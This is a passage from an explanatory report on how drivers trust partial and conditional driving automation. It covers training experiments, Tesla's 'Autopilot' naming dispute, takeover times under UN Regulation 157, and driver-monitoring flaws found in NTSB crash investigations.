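Kraus and colleagues see this steady trust as a benefit of transparency, and it probably is one. A driver who has already allowed for a fault learns nothing new from seeing it, so she has no reason to trust the car less. But trust could also stay steady in a driver whom a salesman had falsely assured that the fault was harmless. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know whether trust was at the right level to begin with, which requires measuring what the car can do.

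An experiment in the Japan Automobile Research Institute's simulator compared how a briefing and driving affected trust in Level 2 automation. None of the 55 participants had used such a system before. Each received a briefing of about five minutes, which told them to watch the road and take over if an alert sounded. For 20 participants, the briefing covered little else. Another 15 also heard how the cameras detect other vehicles and why bad weather makes them less accurate, while the remaining 20 heard mainly about the conditions in which the system reaches its limits. The participants then had a short practice drive and a 15-minute automated drive, which ended when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope and an alert told them to take over. They rated their trust four times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

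| Briefing | At the start | After the briefing | After the practice drive | After the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 58.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| How the system works | 50.7 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Where its limits are | 52.3 | 57.5 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

Average trust rose in every group, and the researchers found no reliable difference in the increase between groups. The largest increase came during the practice drive, which was short and uneventful. Hearing about the system's limits did not reduce trust. The people who heard the most about them finished with the highest average trust, though that difference could be due to chance.

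The briefings seemed to affect how quickly people took over. Those who had learned how the system works did so in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with about 2.8 seconds for those who had learned about its limits. The comparison with the basic group, at 2.7 seconds, was not statistically significant. Participants whose trust had grown most also reported slightly more mind-wandering, but the correlation was weak (0.30) and they reported their mind-wandering after the event.

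The researchers concluded that experience builds trust while education improves particular skills. This is plausible, but the study's design only partly supports it. Every participant drove, so there was no comparison group to show how trust would have changed without driving. The two more detailed briefings contained many of the same facts and differed mainly in emphasis, and groups of 15 to 20 would not reveal a small effect. The drive also took place in good conditions, so a warning about fog did not apply.

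The Japanese results and the crashes on Volvo's track despite classroom training suggest that a page in the manual probably won't stop drivers from trusting the system too much after weeks of smooth driving. The Ulm results are more encouraging about explaining a particular event that the driver then experiences. Training might do more if it let drivers see the car lose the lane in a simulated work zone. The Japanese researchers also recommend guided practice near the system's limits, though few car buyers are likely to get such training from a dealer.

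### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Advertising reaches many more drivers than training does, and reaches them earlier. In the model that Kraus and colleagues use, advertising helps set drivers' expectations before experience can correct them. A product's name is the part of the advertising they are most likely to remember.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla over the names of its driver-assistance features. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website described these features from May 2021 as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and said that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department said that the cars could not drive themselves then and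 still could not in December 2025.

An administrative law judge who heard the case in July 2025 concluded that the names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

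Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it discontinued the Autopilot product in January, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

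By then Tesla had also gone to court to overturn the finding. In a filing of 13 February, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), it argues that every buyer and user of these features must have seen several plain warnings that the car does not become autonomous. The company also says the department produced no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. It had earlier claimed that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting, and that the case violated its right to free speech (*Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, Los Angeles Times, 2023). No ruling on the suit seems to have been reported by early October 2026.

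Tesla's point about evidence is a serious one. The department made a legal judgement about what the words suggest, and did not estimate how many drivers believed them or drove differently as a result. The research also gives Tesla some support, since many of Volvo's employees expected the car to deal with the obstacle even though the product had no grand name and they had been explicitly warned. If a few weeks of smooth driving produce overtrust under any name, renaming the product may not change much.

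But the same experiment weakens the claim that warnings solve the problem, since drivers crashed despite them. A driver who reads "You must supervise" learns her duty but not whether the car will stop for a parked lorry, and she can accept that duty while expecting never to have to intervene. The name "Full Self-Driving" wrongly suggests that the car will stop. Adding "Supervised" corrects the description of her role but leaves the words "Full Self-Driving" in place.

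An automated system's name probably influences drivers most in situations where they have little experience with the system. After a month of commuting, a driver knows how her car behaves in her usual traffic, regardless of what the system is called. But if she has never used it in a work zone, the name is one of her few clues to how it will behave there. Researchers can test this by giving randomly assigned groups the same description of a system under different names, then asking what it would do in situations the description doesn't cover. To show an effect on safety, they would also have to observe the groups driving.

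In a separate case, Tesla buyers sought to sue as a group over the company's claims that cars built since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. A federal appeals court decided in 2026 that they could not, because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). Buyers could complete a purchase without visiting the relevant page (Báo Gia Lai, *Tòa phúc thẩm Mỹ hủy quyết định cho phép kiện tập thể*). They have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). The decision concerns whether thousands of people can sue together, so it does not settle whether the claims were false or whether they made anyone drive less carefully.

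### Displays that show uncertainty

Unlike a manual or an advertisement, a display can give the driver information when she needs it. If it showed the car's confidence falling as it approached the cones, she could lower her trust there and raise it again afterwards. This would improve the resolution of her trust, which general advice to be careful cannot do.

There is some evidence that showing drivers the system's uncertainty helps. *From Overtrust to Distrust* cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who could see this uncertainty trusted the system less than a control group and took over faster when asked. The display would have failed if its goal had been to raise trust.

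In a study by Swain and colleagues, described in the same article, another display used augmented reality to show drivers the car's intended path and draw boxes around the objects the car had recognised. It reduced drivers' stress, and they found the system more useful and were more inclined to use it. These results leave open whether the drivers were any better at spotting what the car had missed. If the car fails to recognise a lorry, the display draws no box around it, and people are not good at noticing that something is absent.

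To judge a display, researchers would have to compare situations the system can handle with situations it can't. A useful display makes drivers' trust differ more between the two, or at least how closely they watch. A display that makes drivers happier everywhere has also raised their trust where the system can't cope, such as in a work zone. *Trust in automated vehicles* criticizes some researchers for still aiming for maximum trust regardless of the technology.

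Even a well-designed display depends on the car detecting its own difficulty. If the software mistakes the back of a white lorry for open sky, it may calculate a high probability that the road is clear, and the display will show the driver that high confidence. Frequent false alarms could also teach drivers to ignore warnings.

The Japanese participants who had learned how the system works spent more time looking at the displays in the car. The researchers counted this as better monitoring, and it may have been, but hazards such as a lorry are outside the car. Carsten (2018) makes a related criticism of designers who assume that drivers are alert and want to know everything the car is doing. He argues that the interface must also make sure that drivers pay enough attention and have correct expectations.

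Explanations have similar limits. A message such as "Slowing for roadworks" may help a driver understand some of what the car can recognise, particularly if she would otherwise have taken the braking for a fault. It can also make her overconfident, because a car that correctly identifies one work zone may miss the next. The most useful message for a supervising driver is usually about what the car cannot do, and she needs it early enough to act.

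### When distrust costs lives

Most of the experiments focus on overtrust, since a driver who relies on the car too much may crash while researchers are watching. Disuse gives them no such event to observe. If a driver keeps the system switched off and crashes after drifting out of her lane, the statistics count it as an ordinary crash.

Distrust can still lead to many avoidable crashes if the system is safer than manual driving. Suppose a group of drivers would have 1,000 serious crashes a year driving manually and 800 if they all used the system, including crashes caused by overtrust. If 40% of them refuse to use it, the group would have 880 crashes, 80 more than if everyone used it.

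Now suppose a frightening safety campaign scares some users away, so that only 40% of drivers still switch the system on. The remaining users are more careful, and with that level of care the system would cut 1,000 crashes to 750 instead of 800 if everyone used it. The total is now 40% of 750 plus 60% of 1,000, which is 900 crashes. That is 20 more than before the campaign, even though each remaining user is safer.

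The argument holds only if the system reduces crashes as people actually use it. If it does not, leaving it off causes no additional deaths, and a sceptical driver is right. The evidence that Level 2 systems reduce crashes is still limited, so a commuter who prefers to steer for herself may be giving up only comfort. If she distrusted a Level 4 taxi, she would drive herself home instead, perhaps late at night and tired. Whether this is more dangerous depends on how safe the taxi is.

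## How long does a driver need to take back control?

A driver whose trust in a Level 3 car matches its reliability may still be unready when prompted to take over. She may have been reading for twenty minutes and not know what is in the next lane, and at 130 km/h the car travels 36 metres every second. SAE International's definition entitles her to "sufficient time" but does not specify how long that is.

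### From the signal to steady control

Suppose the commuter is reading the news on her phone when the takeover request sounds. She has to notice the signal, look up, and work out where her lane leads, what is ahead and who is beside her. Then she has to decide whether to brake, change lanes or carry on, get her hands and feet into position, and act. Her first movements may be clumsy, so she also needs time to correct them before the car runs steadily again. These steps overlap, and her hands can be on the wheel before she understands the reason for the request.

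Researchers don't all measure takeover time to the same point. An international standard defines it as the time from the request to the start of manual driving, which some researchers take to mean the first touch of the wheel and others the first deliberate input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the deliberate input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They note that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. Understanding the scene does depend on the situation, so measuring only to the first touch leaves out much of what makes one takeover harder than another.

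*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* describes an experiment in which drivers received the request to take over only after the car had drifted 1.5 metres sideways. Drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds on average, but needed about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Those who had been watching videos needed 4.7 seconds to reach a safe position, and those who had been reading news needed 5.0. Distraction had little effect on how far the car strayed, but it lengthened the time the car spent out of position.

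*Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* found a similar figure in a simulator study of 20 people, who were ready to drive after a 4.5-second transition. They were least aware of their surroundings after using their phones. Neither result applies directly to a crowded motorway, where there is more to understand. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that a quick takeover is not necessarily safe, so researchers also judge takeovers by how hard drivers brake and steer and how much room they leave around an obstacle.

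### The average driver and the slow one

Most early experiments staged emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied calmer handovers, such as one before a motorway exit. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph with and without a second task. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, the car travelled half a mile during the slowest takeover. Drivers with a second task were slower, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers should consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

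The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have needed less time, since nothing was forcing her to hurry. The largest collection of results has the same problem. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 takeover times, nearly all of them averages for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had received a 60-second countdown, so its members had good reason to finish what they were doing first.

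Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives a better idea of what causes delay.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
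| A request, compared with no request | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 48 metres during the extra time a driver needs when holding a device. Watching a film on a fixed screen adds much less delay, which suggests that part of the problem is having to put the device down. The benefit of practice is nearly as large as the delay from holding a device, but it may not last. In these experiments, the second takeover came soon after the first, when participants had good reason to expect another, whereas a Level 3 owner might go weeks between difficult requests. Age had no consistent effect.

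These numbers also understate how slow individual drivers can be. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on their results, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that single drivers could take much longer than the averages, and that "collisions are outliers" in the distribution. The share of very slow drivers depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. In an invented example, takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. About 1 driver in 4,300 would take more than 10 seconds if the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, compared with about 1 in 90 if they followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. Liang and colleagues report that real takeover times do have such a tail.

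Drivers given very little time to take back control respond quickly but badly, according to a review by Liang and colleagues. With more time, they drive more steadily and crash less, but beyond a certain point extra time stops helping, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The reviewers therefore want cars to predict how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and add a margin. This is sensible, but the unusually slow drivers who most need the margin are presumably also the hardest to predict.

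Another reason for caution is that only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car rather than a simulator. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers that took an average of just 1.14 seconds. If those drivers were already watching the road, as test drivers should be, we can't infer much from that average about how long someone reading a newspaper would need.

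### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns this problem into approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads. The original text limited them to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, and the same number of seconds now covers a lot more road:

| Time after the request | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
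|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the average in Zhang and colleagues | 45 m | 98 m |
| 4 s | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 s, the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers | 428 m | 928 m |

The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The demand must come early enough that "sufficient time is provided for a safe transition to manual driving". It starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and include a vibration or a similar physical warning. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand", which ends in a standstill.

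If the commuter has fallen asleep at 130 km/h, her car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest rate normally intended under the regulation for this manoeuvre. It stops after another 9 seconds and 163 metres, which is 19 seconds and about 524 metres after the request. When the system knows about an event beforehand, such as her exit, it has to make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A driver as slow as the slowest one in Southampton would therefore usually end up in a stationary car rather than a collision. That is much better, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still dangerous, even with its hazard lights on.

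The ten seconds of warning are not guaranteed, though drivers could easily assume they are. A quick response matters most in the cases where drivers may get less. Roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry may not allow that much notice, and then the system only has to issue the request when it detects them. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or swerve. After a severe failure, the system may begin the stop immediately and, in the regulation's words, "may no longer be capable of fulfilling the requirements".

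The system must also check that the driver is available. If it cannot confirm this from at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a takeover request. The car's screens must stop showing films and games as soon as a request begins. This rule doesn't cover handheld phones, although Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device was among the largest causes of delay.

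The fourth supplement to Regulation 157, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists as adopted, mainly concerns engine restarts and lane changes. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a larger change. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted an international regulation for automated driving systems in general. The new regulation requires manufacturers to make a structured case that their system is safe. Under a proposed fifth supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules.

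### When no request comes

All of these times start when the car signals the driver to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations beyond their abilities and found that they gave this signal only about half a second before leaving their lane, less time than even the fastest group average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. A signal that late is of little use to the driver, though it can serve later as evidence that the car gave one.

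A system that does not detect its own failure issues no takeover request. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control and to check itself continuously for faults, but a self-check may find no fault if the camera is working properly and the software misinterprets the image. If the car does not detect a lorry in its lane, the driver's takeover time is undefined because there is no request from which to measure it.

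In the experiments without a takeover request, participants were on average only 0.58 seconds slower than in those with one, but they had a visible event to respond to, and many were probably watching for one. A driver reading a book would feel a tyre burst, but she does not see the lorry and feels nothing until the car hits it. Bainbridge thought that only an automatic response was adequate for this kind of sudden failure. Takeover experiments can't measure how often such failures happen, because the experimenters decide when to stage them.

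### Can she be blamed for not watching?

Suppose the commuter's Level 3 car hits the worker beside the maintenance lorry. The car had issued no takeover request, and the commuter was reading. A video shows the lorry in plain view for several seconds, and the worker's lawyer argues that any driver who had been watching the road would have braked.

There is a case for holding her to that standard. She chose to read. The worker never agreed that a carmaker could excuse her from watching the road, and a permission in an owner's manual does not bind him. If she put other people at risk to read a newspaper, perhaps she should answer for it.

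The driver's permission to stop watching the road came from the authorities that approved the system for this use as well as from the carmaker. Under United Nations rules for driver assistance such as Level 2, "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". The rules for automated lane keeping instead put the system "in primary control", and Britain's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it as performing the driving task "instead of the driver" in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Blaming her for failing to watch would withdraw that permission after the fact. If she must watch anyway to be safe from blame, she has paid for a Level 3 car but can use it only as a Level 2 car. The comparison with a watching driver is also less clear than the lawyer suggests, because more than a quarter of the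 unwarned drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle while looking at it.

It seems fairer to judge her by the duties she still had, which were to stay awake, keep her belt on and be able to notice a request to take over. If she looked up and saw the lorry, she should have braked even without a request, because she then knew of the danger and could prevent the harm. The same reasoning applies to a driver who has seen her car fail at these roadworks before and switches the system on there again.

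The case is harder when she does receive a request to take over and responds to it. Under Regulation 157, a driver can end automated driving by taking hold of the wheel while looking mainly at the road ahead. She might do both within three seconds and still need another two to understand the scene. If she hits the worker in those two seconds, the car's records may show that she was driving. The records would be accurate, but she should be held only to the standard of a competent person who had been reading three seconds earlier. Some countries have statutes that protect drivers from liability, but these determine only who can be prosecuted or sued, not whether the driver did wrong.

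### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

The best argument for Level 3 is that people can do what it requires of them. The driver has to respond to a loud signal rather than watch for rare failures, and if she doesn't respond, the approved systems stop the car. She can also do other things while the car drives. On this view, a car that monitors the road itself and sometimes needs the driver to take over is safer than one that steers very well but relies on her to catch its mistakes.

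Critics reply that the handover is hard to make safe. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* explains that the car must detect that it is reaching its limits and then keep driving safely for several seconds in conditions it may not be able to interpret. A car that can do this and then stop by itself already does much of what Level 4 requires, so the critics see little reason to keep the driver as a backup. FleetPoint also reports that developing a Level 3 system can cost up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as Level 2, and that liability for crashes may move to the manufacturer.

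FleetPoint also claims that Tesla's approach avoids the handover problem by keeping the driver engaged, but this is true only if the driver actually stays engaged. Level 2 drivers also have to take over when the system reaches its limits, often without being asked to, so the argument for skipping Level 3 supports waiting for Level 4 much more strongly than it supports staying at Level 2.

Most carmakers that had Level 3 products or plans in Europe have gone back to Level 2, at least for now. Mercedes-Benz met the international requirements in December 2021 and offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, at up to 60 km/h and later 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It left the system out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026, citing weak demand and high costs. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now says Drive Pilot came too early. The company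 is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date, and it does not expect Level 4 in its private cars until after 2030.

BMW planned to drop its Personal Pilot L3 with the revised 7 Series in April 2026. According to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes'in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, a Level 2 package at about €1,450 was expected to replace the €6,000 system. The cheaper package works at up to 130 km/h instead of 60, but the driver has to watch the road. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 technology was ready for use, then shelved it before selling any.

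Regulators do not seem to have forced Mercedes-Benz and BMW to pull back from Level 3. Germany had allowed both companies to sell Level 3 cars, and neither system came near the UN speed limit of 130 km/h. But BMW gave the cost of meeting regulatory requirements as one of its reasons, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. In the United States, Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that customers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year. China has given Volkswagen a permit to test a Level 3 system.

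## Can driver monitoring keep people attentive?

A Level 2 car depends on a driver whose attention tends to fade, so many of these cars have a driver monitoring system. Its sensors and software estimate whether she is attentive and warn her if she is not. Sensors cannot measure attention directly, so carmakers rely on indirect signs of it, such as the force of her hands on the wheel or the direction of her eyes.

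### What the sensors measure

A torque sensor detects turning force on the steering wheel. The software is designed to treat this force as a sign that the driver's hands are on the wheel, and hands on the wheel as a sign that she is ready to steer, but either sign can be wrong. When IIHS studied drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, about half of the reminders to hold the wheel came while the driver had at least one hand on it but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver can also hold the wheel firmly while reading a message.

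Torque sensing can also allow drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes an earlier Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in which Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and the sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The investigation itself concerned two crashes of the Ford Mustang Mach-E, which has both a torque sensor and a camera.

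The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver. Software estimates the position of her head and the direction of her gaze, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, a side window, the instruments or the central screen. It counts her as attentive only when her gaze is in the windscreen zone. The gaze estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 6.6 cm at a distance of 91 cm.

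A camera comes closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor does, but it still records only where the driver's eyes point. The drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track were looking at it. Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it doesn't work while the automation is steering.

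| What the car measures | What it stands in for | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Turning force on the wheel | Hands ready to steer | She rests her hands too lightly, or holds the wheel while reading |
| Head position | Looking at the road | Her head faces forward but her eyes do not |
| Gaze direction | Seeing and understanding the traffic | Something blocks her view, or she sees a hazard and leaves it to the car |
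| Time since she last looked at the road | Distraction | Many short looks away add up |
| Response to an alert | Readiness to take over | She learns what stops the alert |

### From a chime to a stop

Each system needs rules for when to warn the driver and what to do if she ignores the warning. The two Mach-Es were running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. In this mode, the car relies on the camera to monitor the driver. If she looks away from the windscreen for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If she is looking at the instruments, where the warning appears, the chime sounds three seconds after the warning.

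If she still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a signal she can feel. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings. At 75 mph, the car covers about 170 metres during the five seconds before the first alert.

Each stage has a different purpose. A chime can regain the attention of a driver who is absorbed in the navigation menu. Slowing the car limits the damage if she is unconscious and can't respond to alerts. Some systems also lock her out of the automation for the rest of the trip. This doesn't restore her attention at that moment, but the threat of it may discourage her from ignoring alerts.

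Shorter timers catch distraction earlier but also cause more false alarms, such as when drivers check a mirror or look over their shoulder. In the Mach-E, the rule for restarting the timer mattered as much as its length. Any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

Shortly before ten at night, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 through San Antonio, at about 75 mph with BlueCruise on. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. Neither he nor his car braked or steered away, and the collision killed the Honda's driver.

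An attentive driver would have had a good chance of avoiding the crash. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him, without cruise control, had changed lanes in time. The driver who crashed told the police that he was following directions to a charging station and that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He had bought the car new and driven it for nearly 12,000 miles, so the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor.

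The car was unlikely to stop on its own. Ford had programmed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and cause needless braking. The owner's manual warned that the system would not avoid crashes but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not detect a hazard, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react in similar conditions. In practice, the driver was the only safeguard, and only the monitoring system checked whether he was paying attention.

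It had alerted him twice in the last half minute, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Both times he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. After the second alert he did not look away for that long again, and this is how he spent the last five seconds:

| Looking at | Duration | Ford's timer at the end | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
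| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

He looked at the road for one second out of five, but the timer never got past 1.6 seconds. The software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each of his looks at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum recommended by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, in its guidelines for in-car devices.

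His glances at the road were too short to be much use. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard. Drivers also don't expect a stopped car on a quiet motorway at night. The NTSB also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, in which people driving by hand took about two seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and crashed more often than after shorter glances.

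A cumulative count deals with this pattern better. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, expects a warning when the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within thirty, and only a two-second look at the road clears the count. If the driver in San Antonio had kept repeating his last five seconds, Ford's timer would never have set off an alert, while the cumulative count would have reached its limit after 12.4 seconds.

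Whether such a count would have prevented this crash is less certain. The NTSB added the two long looks that set off the alerts to the four seconds in the table, and estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. But most of the first long look must have come before those 30 seconds began, so the records establish only about ten seconds of looking away within them. The gaze record also does not show how long he looked up after the second alert. If he watched the road for two seconds, Euro NCAP's count would have restarted and reached at most five seconds by the time of impact. Otherwise, it would have been close to or above ten seconds, enough to justify another warning.

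The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. Nobody could establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes someone is drunk.

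### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E through a work zone on Interstate 95 with BlueCruise on. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver had braked or steered.

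The monitoring system alerted her 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze on the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. It also saved one photograph of her facing forward with her eyes open, holding an object that resembles a phone. Investigators tested the same model with another driver, and the system classified looking at a phone in the line of sight as looking at the road. The NTSB concluded that the system could not tell the two apart, and that she could have used a phone without getting an alert.

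This does not prove that she was using one. Phone records show no call or text message at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone. She was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Speeding cut the time she had a clear view of the Elantra to at most about five seconds, from almost eight at the speed limit.

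The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the driver's alcohol impairment and distraction. Cannabis may have worsened the impairment. The distraction, likely by a phone, stemmed from her relying too much on BlueCruise and misusing it. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the car's speed-limit assistant, though even the assistant would have let her set a speed 20 mph above the limit.

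The NTSB did not list driver monitoring among the causes of either crash. It treated the flaws in monitoring as separate findings, and the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion. The flaws explain why two disengaged drivers got no alert in the last seconds before they crashed, but they don't show that an alert would have made a drunk driver brake in time.

### What the NTSB recommended and how Ford replied

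The NTSB asked Ford to change the monitoring system in its new cars so that it warns drivers about short distractions that add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and times its alerts so that drivers look away as briefly as possible. It asked NHTSA to require the same abilities in all new Level 2 passenger cars. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on while BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter limits on speeding. Other recommendations cover how crash data is recorded and reported.

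Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The company promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". In a fuller version of the statement, published by CarPro, Ford called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". That is accurate for the Mach-E driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the police found no sign that the Mach-E driver was drunk. The man he hit had alcohol in his blood.

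Ford's point about defects also doesn't cover design choices, such as having the timer reset after a fifth of a second. The company could fairly reply that its system was better than most. The NTSB says that monitoring both gaze and steering is an improvement on monitoring steering alone, and praises Ford for restricting hands-free driving to motorways it has mapped. According to CBT News, the board also concluded that the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

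### What fourteen new Tesla users learned

IIHS and the AgeLab studied how monitoring affects ordinary drivers over time, which two crashes cannot show. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied only on a torque sensor to monitor drivers. When it could not detect the driver's hands, it showed a reminder, then gave more insistent visual and audible alerts, and eventually stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

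The volunteers drove a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 of the warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the threat of losing Autopilot apparently did not deter everyone.

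Between the first week and the fourth, they received 26% more first reminders per 1,000 miles, but the rate of escalations fell by 64%.

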